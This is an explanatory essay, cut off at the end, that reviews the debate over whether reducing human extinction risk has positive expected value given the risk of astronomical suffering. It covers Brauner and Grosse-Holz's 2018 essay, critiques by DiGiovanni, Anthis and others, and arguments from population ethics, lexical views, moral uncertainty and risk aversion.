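# Is reducing extinction risk good in expectation, given the risk of astronomical suffering?

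## The question, the 2018 essay and the replies

Extinction risk reduction is work that lowers the probability that humanity dies out without successors. It includes preparing for engineered pandemics, preventing nuclear war and keeping advanced AI systems under control. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, treat this work as a leading priority, chiefly because so many beings could live in the future. If humanity's descendants settle other planets and star systems, vastly more beings could live there than on Earth. Nearly all expected future lives would then come after space colonization, the spread of agents from Earth or elsewhere beyond their home planet. The question is whether it is good for humanity to survive and colonize space.

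Much of the doubt concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018), the essay at the centre of the dispute, gives an example. A civilization that settles many star systems needs labour, and digital minds might supply it cheaply. Suppose that some of these minds can feel, and that distress happens to make them work better. Their owners wish them no harm, but they ignore the minds' welfare and copy the software wherever there is work to do. Suffering could then reach an astronomical scale without anyone wanting it.

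The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, defines an s-risk more narrowly in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, as an outcome that locks "a significant fraction of future sentient beings" into intense misery. A galaxy of mostly happy beings could contain more suffering than Earth ever has and still fall outside this definition, because the miserable could be a tiny fraction of its population. On the symmetric total view, an outcome's value is all happiness minus all suffering, with equal amounts cancelling out, so that galaxy might be very good. Someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness, might consider it a disaster.

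Nobody knows which future will come about, so the dispute is about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A future optimist thinks the expected value of human space colonization is positive, and a future pessimist thinks it is negative. A pessimist can still think a terrible future is unlikely, because a small probability of a bad enough outcome can outweigh a large probability of a mildly good one.

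### The accounting

Optimists and pessimists can both use the same sum:

*Value of an effort = change in the probability of survival × (value if humanity survives − value if it does not) + side effects*

The subtraction in brackets follows a footnote by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who add that using it alone is unfair to extinction risk reduction because it leaves out other benefits. The value without humanity may not be zero, because something else might colonize space in humanity's place.

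The invented numbers in the table show how the sign of the expected value can depend on each term. In this example, an effort raises the chance of survival by one in a thousand, and each row changes one number from the row above.

| Situation | Value if humanity survives | Value if it does not | Side effects | Value of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optimist expects an empty universe after extinction | +10 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |
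| A pessimist expects the same | −20 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| The pessimist comes to expect a worse civilization in humanity's place | −20 | −50 | 0 | +0.03 |
| The effort also makes an arms race slightly worse | −20 | −50 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

In the third row, the pessimist still thinks human colonization is bad but supports preventing extinction anyway. The fourth row shows that a harm of 0.05 from side effects can outweigh a difference of 30 between the two futures, because only the difference is scaled down by the small change in the probability of survival.

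### What Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued

Brauner and Grosse-Holz posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 December 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, funded the work, and the authors state that the views are their own. The essay should be read carefully because the funder has an interest in the answer, though the authors also took comments from Brian Tomasik and Lukas Gloor, who write about suffering-focused ethics.

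Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by assuming that what happens over the coming billions of years matters morally, and that people should aim to satisfy their reflected preferences, meaning what they would want after ideal reflection with full information. Most of the essay also assumes consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by the states of the world they bring about. The parts that estimate the value of colonization further assume welfarism, so they count only the welfare of sentient beings and add it up across individuals. This sum leaves out other reasons someone may have to oppose extinction, such as that it would wrong the people now alive or betray the generations who built civilization.

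In part one of the essay, the authors estimate the value of the future if humanity survives. They start by extrapolating from the present and reach no clear answer, because colonists might take along great numbers of wild animals whose lives may be bad. In their model, whether the value is positive or negative depends on the weight given to animals with small brains. They then argue that future agents with powerful tools will probably either share the preferences we would have after reflection or be indifferent to them, and will seldom want the exact opposite. They therefore expect more resources to go into creating value than into creating its opposite. They conclude that colonization has positive expected value on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority, of welfarist views".

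The last topic of part one is option value, which here means the value of letting later, better-informed agents decide whether to colonize space. The authors think it is only a weak reason to favor survival under deep uncertainty, even though wiser descendants could stay at home if colonization would be bad. They illustrate this with a made-up example, which puts even odds on whether a suffering-focused view or a more balanced one is correct, and even odds on whether indifferent or good agents will control the future. On the suffering-focused view, colonization is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, the figures are −5 and +100. If the two questions are independent, the average is −3.75. If the agents can choose whether to colonize, good agents who find that the suffering-focused view is correct will stay at home, which turns the −10 into 0 and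 raises the average to −1.25. Indifferent agents colonize regardless, so the −100 remains, and option value helps least in the futures that contain most of the harm.

Part two concerns the universe without humanity. Space might instead be colonized by another species that evolves on Earth, by extraterrestrials, or by a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these colonizers to do worse than humans by the standard of our reflected preferences. They add that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. However, they count colonization by an AI that has escaped human control on both sides of the comparison. A footnote defines human colonization to include it, while part two treats it as an alternative to human colonization.

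Part three covers side effects. Work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. Such catastrophes could leave the survivors with worse values and less cooperation. The authors roughly estimate that preventing them has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They also expect much of this work to promote peace and coordination.

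Overall, they find the expected value of extinction risk reduction neutral on some views and extremely positive on others. To test the lower end, they construct the most sceptical position they can, one that is strongly suffering-focused, unlikely to change on reflection, and far from what most people value. On that view, they find targeted work against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty". One of their headings calls the value of reducing non-AI extinction risks "robustly positive", which is too strong. On a strongly suffering-focused view, part one of the essay gives a negative value, and only the more speculative estimates in parts two and three bring the total back to around zero.

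They are more cautious about priorities. Reducing extinction risk seems urgent to them and unusually effective at changing the far future, and they want it to be a key part of the movement's long-term work. But they say they cannot settle whether the next unit of money or effort should go to it. They also accept that people with very suffering-focused views would probably do better to work on something else.

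### The replies

Anthony DiGiovanni published a detailed critique in 2021, arguing that the value of reducing extinction risk is not robustly positive. DiGiovanni grants that it is probably positive for a utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering about equally, but argues that other reasonable views lead to a different answer, including views on which no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. DiGiovanni also argues that Brauner and Grosse-Holz were too hopeful about what future agents will do. The critique nonetheless opposes trying to make extinction more likely.

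DiGiovanni was close to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) but does not appear to have been on its staff at the time. CLR took over the s-risk work of the Foundational Research Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation in early 2020, and gave DiGiovanni a grant for junior researchers that year. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists the critique with the work of summer fellows and grantees, separately from staff publications. By the end of 2022, DiGiovanni was in CLR's research group on the causes of conflict.

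The Center on Long-Term Risk's statements on the question are mild. In its 2022 fundraiser, the centre offered donors three possible reasons to support work on s-risks. They may hold suffering-focused values and care about the long term, they may think such work is neglected, or they may doubt that the future's expected value is high enough to put preventing extinction ahead of improving the future. None of these requires believing that survival is bad. This mildness may be partly diplomatic, so the centre's publications may not reliably show what its researchers thought. It had written communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. The guidelines advise people focused on s-risks to discuss pessimistic views of the future in a nuanced way and to consider stressing cooperation and moral uncertainty. In 2021 the centre extended its commitment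 to them until at least the end of 2022.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering (another group concerned with s-risks), sat on the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk and commented on the next major reply. In 2020, he and David Althaus wrote about reducing the long-term risks from malevolent people. Reducing those risks could improve the future whether or not reducing extinction risk is good in expectation.

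The next reply was *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022), published on 30 June 2022. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern expands to new kinds of beings, denied that the expected value of human expansion is highly positive. The essay lists six arguments for a positive value, six for a negative one and eleven that could count either way, and Anthis gave them subjective weights in a spreadsheet. Across different ways of combining such weights, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the methods gave each result, not how likely the future is to go badly. Anthis also warns that the arguments overlap and that readers should treat all such estimates with great caution.

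The third reply, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, came from a team in the Red Teaming Challenge, a 2022 programme in which the organization Training for Good had participants criticize influential claims. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues say at the start that they committed themselves to attacking the thesis before doing much research, so their post is a useful collection of objections but poor evidence of what informed people conclude. After making the strongest case he could for extinction, Konstantin Pilz still judges survival positive in expectation. He thinks the most extreme futures account for most of the expected value, and he finds an AI system that deliberately maximizes value much easier to imagine than one that deliberately maximizes its opposite. He remains unsure and reports having spent less time on the work than he had hoped.

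### Negative, unknown or merely not the best

The debate contains three separate claims: that reducing extinction risk has negative expected value, that nobody knows whether its expected value is positive or negative, and that its value is positive but other work would do more good. These replies are easy to lump together, though, as the view that humanity would be better off extinct.

Few of the participants say outright that reducing extinction risk is bad in expectation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the closest statements in a footnote. Tomasik no longer supports efforts against existential risks other than those from AI. Gloor considers most extinction work unpromising for people whose main concern is avoiding very bad outcomes, and thinks some of it may be harmful by their standards. But David Pearce, a philosopher who also puts abolishing suffering first, points out that only humans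 or their successors could ever end the suffering of wild animals. People who share a concern for suffering can still disagree about whether reducing extinction risk is good, because they have different views about what survivors would do and what would happen without them.

DiGiovanni's position is closest to the claim that the sign of the expected value is unknown. Anyone willing to assign a probability to every outcome can calculate an expected value, so "unknown" must mean that the answer changes from positive to negative under changes in the assumptions that a reasonable person could accept. This weakens the reason for choosing extinction risk reduction over work whose expected value is more dependably positive, but it gives no reason to oppose it.

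Anthis's position is harder to classify. The stated conclusion, that the value is not highly positive, is compatible with all three claims, but about 70% of the reported totals are negative. Anthis recommends moving some resources from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future, which could be right even if survival is good on balance.

To show that other work would do more good, critics have to estimate the value of that work as well, which is difficult. At the end of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk judged that its best candidate interventions against s-risks were either indirect, such as further research, or not yet robust enough to carry out.

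## Moral arguments: can happiness outweigh extreme suffering?

Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether humanity's survival would be good. Suppose both expect a surviving humanity to produce 1,000 units of happiness and 10 units of extreme suffering, and both expect an empty universe, worth zero, if humanity dies out. On the symmetric total view, which gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness, survival is worth 1,000 − 10 = +990. For someone who gives each unit of suffering 200 times the weight of a unit of happiness, it is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Survival is worse than extinction at any weight above 100.

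A lexical view has no such exchange rate. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. People who hold a suffering-focused lexical view compare outcomes by their extreme suffering first, and consider happiness only to break a tie. They would judge the future in the example to be worse than an empty universe, and a trillion units of happiness would not change that.

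### DiGiovanni's route to a lexical view

DiGiovanni starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003 as an implication of the symmetric total view. In an example with invented numbers, one world has one million people at a welfare level of +100 and no suffering. A second world has ten million people in torment at −100 and 1.2 billion others with lives barely worth living, at +1. Total welfare is 100 million in the first world and 1.2 billion − 1 billion = 200 million in the second, so the second is better on the symmetric total view. On this view, enough barely good lives will always make the second world better, however happy the first world is and however many people are in torment in the second.

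To explain what is wrong with this, DiGiovanni proposes the Perfection Dominance Principle. It holds that a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers is never worse than a world containing beings whose lives are nothing but extreme suffering, no matter who else lives there.

Giving suffering more weight does not satisfy the principle. At a weight of 200, the torment in the second world counts for −200 billion, but 201 billion barely good lives still make that world better than the first. A higher weight only raises the number of lives needed. DiGiovanni also considers a rule under which only intense happiness can outweigh intense suffering. That fails too, because a barely good life could contain extreme bliss and slightly less extreme agony, and enough such lives would outweigh the torment. DiGiovanni therefore favours views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently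 intense suffering.

The last step applies this to the real future. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that astronomically many future beings will live in misery, alongside many more whose lives are neutral or good. That future resembles a milder version of the second world. But the principle is about choosing between such a world and a perfect one, while the question about extinction is about choosing between such a world and an empty one. Someone who judges worlds by their average welfare could accept the principle and still think a mostly happy future is better than nothing. DiGiovanni sets average views aside because they have other well-known problems, so the argument works only for people who already add up value across individuals.

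DiGiovanni does not present this as a proof. Arrhenius showed that five principles of population ethics, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true, so every view must reject at least one of them. DiGiovanni concludes that people should be very uncertain whether symmetric or suffering-focused views are correct.

### Objections to lexical views

One objection is that if it makes no moral difference how suffering is divided among individuals, a vast number of pinpricks could add up to as much suffering as torture, and DiGiovanni's principle would seem to forbid a paradise that contained them. DiGiovanni replies that symmetric views have an equally strange result, in which brief moments of the faintest pleasure outweigh the torment of real individuals. This is true, but it only shows that both sides have a problem. DiGiovanni also replies, successfully, that a lexical view can set its threshold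 by the intensity of each experience, so that pinpricks never reach it, however many there are.

That reply faces an objection from continuity. An hour of agony for one person seems less bad than an hour of very slightly milder agony for a thousand people. If we repeat this step enough times, we conclude that some number of pinpricks is worse than the original agony. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of a lexical view have to say that at some step, no amount of the slightly milder pain can outweigh the stronger one. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, points out that the threshold need not lie at an exact physical value, such as the temperature of a hot object, because defenders can define it by how bad an experience is. This corrects a caricature of the view, but the steps above already compare experiences. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality: a variety of possible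 views* compares the disputed step to the one between a neutral state and a very slightly bad one, which can be tiny and still mark a difference in kind. The comparison is weak because a neutral state contains nothing bad to multiply, while the disputed step has pain on both sides.

DiGiovanni answers the continuity objection with a parallel from decision theory. Someone who repeatedly accepts a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize will eventually trade a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Many people refuse that overall trade, so they already reject some step in a chain of trades that each look reasonable. This reply shows that such chains are not decisive, but it does not make the particular break in a lexical view any easier to believe.

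Small probabilities are also a problem for lexical views. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, describes a choice between ten years of annoying pain and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Someone who applies a lexical view to expected amounts of suffering must choose the ten years of annoying pain. This may be a bigger problem than the threshold, because almost all everyday decisions slightly change the probability of extreme suffering.

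Critics also suspect that scope neglect, the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to numbers, is at work here. Perhaps no amount of happiness seems enough because nobody can imagine a large enough amount. DiGiovanni replies that symmetric intuitions have suspicious origins too. Evolution favours creatures that find their lives worth living, and many pleasures that seem to make up for suffering are valuable partly because they relieve it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* adds that even a strong bias need not, on balance, make people underrate large amounts of mild discomfort. These replies weaken the objection, but doubting both sets of intuitions is no reason to adopt a lexical view.

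### A week of the worst torture

In the red team's post by Pilz and colleagues, Aaron Bergman offers a more direct argument. It begins with the choice of whether to accept a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, for any length of time. Bergman lists three possible positions:

- You would refuse.
- You would refuse, but you think a perfectly rational and self-interested hedonist would accept, because good arguments show that enough happiness can offset any harm.
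- You would accept, because of those same arguments.

Bergman claims that no such arguments exist and that, without them, people should trust the intuition that some harms are too great to offset. Bergman takes an essay by Holden Karnofsky as the best opposing case. Karnofsky argues that a small enough risk of something arbitrarily horrible can be worth a modest benefit, and his main example is a tiny risk of early death. Bergman objects that death takes away something good, which is different from undergoing torture. But Bergman concedes that it seems counterintuitive for a rational hedonist to never walk to the shop because doing so risks torture.

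A commenter pointed out that Bergman had left out a fourth position, in which someone would accept the trade but believes a perfectly rational hedonist would refuse it. Bergman admitted forgetting it but thought it the least common. The omission matters little, because a person in this position already agrees with Bergman about what is rational.

More seriously, Bergman's list is written as if everyone who accepts the trade does so because of an argument. Some people would accept it on intuition alone, and if people without an argument should trust their intuitions, they should go on accepting it. Bergman's case therefore supports people who already refuse the trade, but gives those who accept it on intuition little reason to change their minds.

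### Mogensen on the value of survival

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives from two premises and some structural assumptions the lexical conclusion that no amount of well-being can make up for some populations of terrible lives. The argument doesn't rely on anyone's reaction to torture. The first premise is that some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. The second is that adding good lives to the world makes it worse if enough bad lives come with them. It follows from the second premise that for any population of good lives, however large, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. By the first premise, the terrible lives are worse than that number of slightly bad ones, so they outweigh the good lives too. Mogensen leaves open whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

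*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) describes a view that rejects the second premise. On this view, each life has two scores, one for higher goods such as autonomy and creativity and one for ordinary pleasure and pain. Totals of the second score matter only when totals of the first are equal. If the roughly nine billion broiler chickens that the United States produced in 2007 had lives only slightly worse than nothing, the best human lives would outweigh any number of such lives. A lexical view can therefore favour survival, but it gives optimists limited help against s-risks because the suffering involved may be extreme.

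Mogensen also examines the popular idea that creating miserable people is bad while creating happy people is neutral. This idea may not favour extinction, though it seems to, since some future people will be miserable and the happy ones will count for nothing. Suppose that one person exists with a welfare of 5. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 each is neutral, so it does not make the world worse. Changing those two people's welfare to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, because one gains more than the other loses. The result, with one miserable life and one good one added, is then no worse than the original world. But the neutrality of good lives can cancel out benefits in the same way, so people who accept this idea also have difficulty showing that extinction would be worse than survival.

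### Acting under moral uncertainty

A common rule for people unsure which moral view is right is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. They score each option on each view, multiply each score by their confidence in that view, and add up the results. In the opening example, someone with 80% confidence in the symmetric view and 20% in the view that weights suffering 200 times would value survival at 0.8 × 990 − 0.2 × 1,000 = +592. If the second view weighted suffering 2,000 times instead, about 5% confidence in it would make the total negative. Both calculations assume a unit of happiness is worth the same on each view, which is open to dispute.

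A lexical view poses a problem for the rule of weighting moral views by our confidence in them. If the view treats extreme suffering as infinitely bad, even slight confidence in it determines the conclusion. DiGiovanni does not rely on this argument, because slight confidence in an absolute moral prohibition would then determine the conclusion too.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that, under this rule, the total view dominates some of its rivals when populations are large. Each happy person added to a population raises total welfare by the same amount, but has less and less effect on average welfare. In a large enough future, even modest confidence in the total view therefore outweighs much greater confidence in the average view. DiGiovanni replies that the stakes on suffering-focused total views also grow without limit. This reply succeeds because the ratio between the stakes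 on the two kinds of total view stays the same as the future grows. If the future in the example were a million times larger, survival would be worth +990 million on the symmetric view and −1,000 million on the view that weights suffering 200 times.

Another weakness Mogensen finds in the argument from large populations is that it assumes the method for comparing value across theories does not depend on population size. Some philosophers instead adjust the theories so that each has equal influence on the choice among the available options. When there are only two options, the difference in value between them is then equally large under every theory, so the choice goes to the option favored by the theories in which we have more total confidence.

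Moral uncertainty is another reason for pessimism. Some reasonable views give suffering more weight than happiness, while few people, if any, defend giving it less, so someone who takes several plausible views seriously will usually give suffering more weight. Mogensen finds the same pattern in views about how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. The serious views set that level at zero or higher, so a person who is uncertain between them should act as if it were somewhat above zero. How much this affects whether survival is good in expectation depends on how many future lives are only slightly good.

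### Risk aversion with ordinary values

The arguments so far lead to pessimism by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that attitudes to risk can also lead to pessimism, even when happiness and suffering count equally. The model has four possible futures and assumes that a long happy one is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

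| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mediocre, or happy but short | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 0.985 |
| Extinction this century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

By ordinary expected value, preventing extinction is clearly good. Pettigrew replaces that rule with one from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which can give worse outcomes more weight than their probability:

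*Weight of an outcome = r(probability of doing at least this well) − r(probability of doing better)*

The last column of the table uses r(p) = p^1.5. A person this risk-averse would value a 50% chance of 100 units about as much as 35 units for certain. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, and the rule ranks a charity that hastens extinction above one that prevents it. This ranking reverses if the happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times what the model assumes.

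Pettigrew adds that decisions on behalf of others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them, so even people who are comfortable with risk might have to choose this way. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions that support doing so, and remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that today's choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to follow. Their most practical objection is that extinction is only one way to avoid a miserable future. If making mediocre or happy futures more likely would reduce the risk of a miserable one by the same amount, everyone should prefer that to extinction, whatever their attitude to risk. This objection holds only if direct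 work against miserable futures can reduce the risk as much, which they think is likely but do not show.

They also find that the rule has an odd consequence. Suppose civilizations on two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, and a moderately risk-averse person considers this gamble not worth taking on either planet. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the gamble on the other planet. If a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores lower even though it might prevent a gamble that is not worth taking under the same rule, which is a reason to doubt the rule as a guide to decisions about extinction.

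Mogensen objects that extinction is risky too, because other agents might colonize space and nobody knows how much welfare exists elsewhere in the universe. Mogensen adds to the model a 20% chance of vast suffering elsewhere and a 20% chance of equally vast happiness. The rule then favours survival even when the exponent is increased from 1.5 to 21. These figures are crude, but they show that Pettigrew's result depends on treating extinction as almost free of risk.

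### What moral argument can settle

We can use moral arguments to show that survival isn't necessarily good just because the future will contain more happiness than suffering, and to work out which forecasts matter to people with different values. Someone who gives suffering 100 times as much weight as happiness needs to know whether the future will contain more than 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, can ignore that ratio but needs to know whether there will be more extreme suffering with humanity or without it.

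Bergman's estimates in the post by Pilz and colleagues depend heavily on such facts. Bergman thinks there is only a 30% chance that reducing extinction risk would be good if it changed nothing else, but a 75% chance that the work people actually do to reduce it is good, mainly because work on AI alignment also reduces s-risks.

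## The historical record and the aims of future agents

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin with the simplest way to forecast the balance of happiness and suffering, which is to imagine more of the present world. They think most human lives are worth living, because in nearly every country more than half of people describe themselves as very or rather happy, though people may exaggerate or judge their lives by standards other than welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think factory-farmed animals, about 93% of all farmed animals, probably have lives worse than not existing. Wild animals are harder to judge, but most belong to small species whose young usually die early and painfully.

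The total then depends on how many beings there are and how much each one counts. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, space colonization has positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

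An example shows why, using rounded numbers that are not the model's own. A human has about 100 billion neurons and a small insect about 100,000. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, one human matters as much as a million insects, but if it is proportional to the square root of neuron count, one human matters only as much as a thousand. Suppose there are 10,000 insects for each colonist, and that insect lives are as bad, relative to their moral weight, as human lives are good. If each human adds 1, the insects subtract 0.01 under the first weighting, for a total of +0.99, and 10 under the second, for a total of −9.

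At today's ratio of at least 100 million insects to each human, the insects in this example would outweigh the people on both scales. The result is therefore positive only if the ratio falls a long way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect it to fall, but they list this among several low-confidence assumptions that could reverse the sign. The model also leaves out digital minds, which could make up most of the future population.

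DiGiovanni argues that even a tiny chance of spreading wildlife matters. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or of simulating them on that scale, adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation. On a suffering-focused view, human survival would then be worse for wild animals than human extinction, unless the survivors ended all wild animal suffering on Earth, which would make the two equal. The probability is a guess, though DiGiovanni intends it to be cautious.

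### Moral progress and factory farming

Optimists point to the abolition of slavery, the spread of human rights and the decline of violence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect concern for animals to keep growing and alternatives to meat to become cheaper, so that factory farming will probably end or improve. But they concede that hard evidence of a general expansion of moral concern is scarce, and that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years. DiGiovanni adds that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong.

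These two trends are compatible. Anthis notes that people often had selfish reasons to behave morally, since extending rights also enlarged the labour supply. He also notes that most progress has benefited a narrow range of beings. People who gained rights could usually bargain, strike or rebel, which chickens cannot do. A digital mind built to work might be as powerless as a chicken, so factory farming is a closer precedent than the extension of human rights. But factory farmers do not want animals to suffer, and many would change their methods if kinder ones were cheaper. The historical record is therefore better evidence that future agents will be indifferent to powerless beings than that they will be cruel to them.

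### The argument from future aims

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument concerns what future agents will want for the world, apart from what they want for themselves. These aims are parallel if they match the preferences we would have after reflection, orthogonal if they concern things we would consider neutral, and opposed if the agents value exactly what we would disvalue.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the aims of future agents who reflect on their values to lean towards being parallel to ours, because those agents will have more knowledge, intelligence and time than we do. If future agents don't reflect, their aims may drift, but there are so many possible aims that they are very unlikely to end up with the exact opposite of ours. For example, an AI that only wants to make paperclips would have no particular aversion to happy people.

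Future altruists could also build minds designed for intense happiness, while indifferent agents would build minds designed for work, and those minds might suffer as a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds designed for the purpose could produce orders of magnitude more intense experience from the same resources. The human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and very little of that goes to peak experiences. Altruists using a small share of resources could therefore create enough happiness to outweigh the accidental suffering from a much larger share.

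Suppose altruists control 10% of possible futures and create 1,000 units of happiness in each, while sadists control 1% and create 1,000 units of suffering in each. Indifferent agents control the other 89% and cause 10 units of suffering in each as a by-product. The expected value is 100 − 10 − 8.9 = 81.1, even though nine in ten futures contain more suffering than happiness. It becomes negative if indifferent agents cause more than about 100 units of suffering per future, or if suffering gets more than about five times the weight of happiness.

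Counting possible aims is weak evidence that opposed aims will be rare, because future agents will not pick their aims at random. Our descendants may inherit human aims, which already include revenge and cruelty, and an agent can create suffering on purpose without opposing everything we value. How people behave now is better evidence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that societies have laws against hurting some others but not against helping them, and that most of the suffering people cause comes from indifference or laziness. If 5% of a society wanted to hurt some group and 95% objected, laws would probably keep the harm below what the 5% wanted, but this protection would disappear if the 95% didn't care.

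### Suffering as a by-product or a threat

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that harmful by-products can outweigh intended benefits, as they think happened with slavery and factory farming. They hope digital minds will fare better than animals. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because a single injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring more than any single meal can increase it, and designers of digital minds need not copy this. They also think that agents with a little concern for suffering could prevent most of it without giving up much. But those agents would have to give up more if suffering made minds work better. Ben West, who published a version of the argument from intentions in 2017, commented on Anthis's essay that he had become more worried about this possibility. He suggested that the most efficient paperclip maker might be one that is really sad about the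 lack of paperclips.

Competition could also eliminate altruists. In the example above, the expected value becomes negative if their share of futures falls below about 2% and indifferent agents take their place. In response, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that competition favours patience over selfishness, because altruists who care about the distant future will also gather power and resources. Brian Tomasik doubts that patient altruists would outcompete corporations and governments, and notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today. DiGiovanni adds that patient agents are not always kind, since a dictator with access to life extension could also plan for the very long term.

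Threats are a more serious problem for the argument. An agent who wants a rival's resources might threaten to create and torture minds that the rival cares about. Carrying out the threat could produce suffering as efficiently as sadism, even if the agent did not value suffering for its own sake, so the rarity of opposed aims gives no protection. Such threats work best against agents who care about others, so some futures that altruists control are also at risk. Mauricio, a commenter on Anthis's essay, thinks failures of cooperation account for most of the expected suffering from s-risks, because many agents have reasons to coerce others and few are sadists.

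Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these conflicts to use few resources because they leave everyone worse off. Anthis adds that threats may rarely need to be carried out, and that agents could commit in advance to ignoring them. DiGiovanni replies that rational agents can still miss large gains from cooperation, for several reasons known from game theory. None of them estimates how often threats would fail and lead to torture.

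### Complex value and simple suffering

Many people who want to improve the long-term future think that a very good world must combine many things, such as freedom, knowledge and real relationships, and would be much worse if one were missing. DiGiovanni argues that suffering alone can make a world very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which may be good but not very good, with a world of intense physical pain, which is very bad.

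If this is right, good may take far more resources to create than harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposed ones. Even then, the harm would outweigh the good if a unit of complex value took more than 40 times as many resources to produce as a unit of suffering. Suffering caused as a by-product would lower this threshold.

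The argument is a problem for anyone who believes that value is complex and also relies on altruists having more resources than sadists. It does not affect people who think happiness is all that matters, because a simple mind in bliss might need no more resources than a simple mind in agony. DiGiovanni also accepts that a few ideal futures could contain enough value to make up for many poor ones.

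### Relieving suffering elsewhere in the universe

Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists beyond Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate how much this could matter to someone who cares only about suffering. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that if it does, altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing those beings' suffering. In expectation, 5% of altruistic resources (0.20 × 0.25) would go to relief. They also assume that a unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create.

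DiGiovanni accepts every step except the ratio of 40 to 1, and considers 10 to 1 the highest reasonable ratio. Agents that spread successfully will probably want more life to exist, so their attempts to help could increase extreme suffering. The table uses the essay's method and gives amounts as shares of all the resources that go to altruistic or opposed aims.

| Altruistic to opposed resources | Suffering relieved | New suffering | Net relief |
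|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% | +2.4% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.75% | 5% | −0.25% |
| 10 to 1 | 4.5% | 10% | −5.5% |

The two amounts are equal at a ratio of about 20 to 1. That threshold also depends on the other guesses. If the chance that the universe already contains such beings were 10% instead of 20%, the ratio would have to be about 40 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound, since altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

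The estimate also leaves out new suffering caused as a by-product, such as the suffering of digital workers. Suppose future agents spend nine times as much on everything else as on altruistic and opposed aims together. If this other spending caused even 0.3% as much suffering per unit of resources as deliberate cruelty does, it would cancel the net relief at 40 to 1. The estimate therefore cannot show that survival would reduce suffering overall, though the chance to relieve existing suffering still counts in favour of survival.

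### Can we leave the decision to our descendants?

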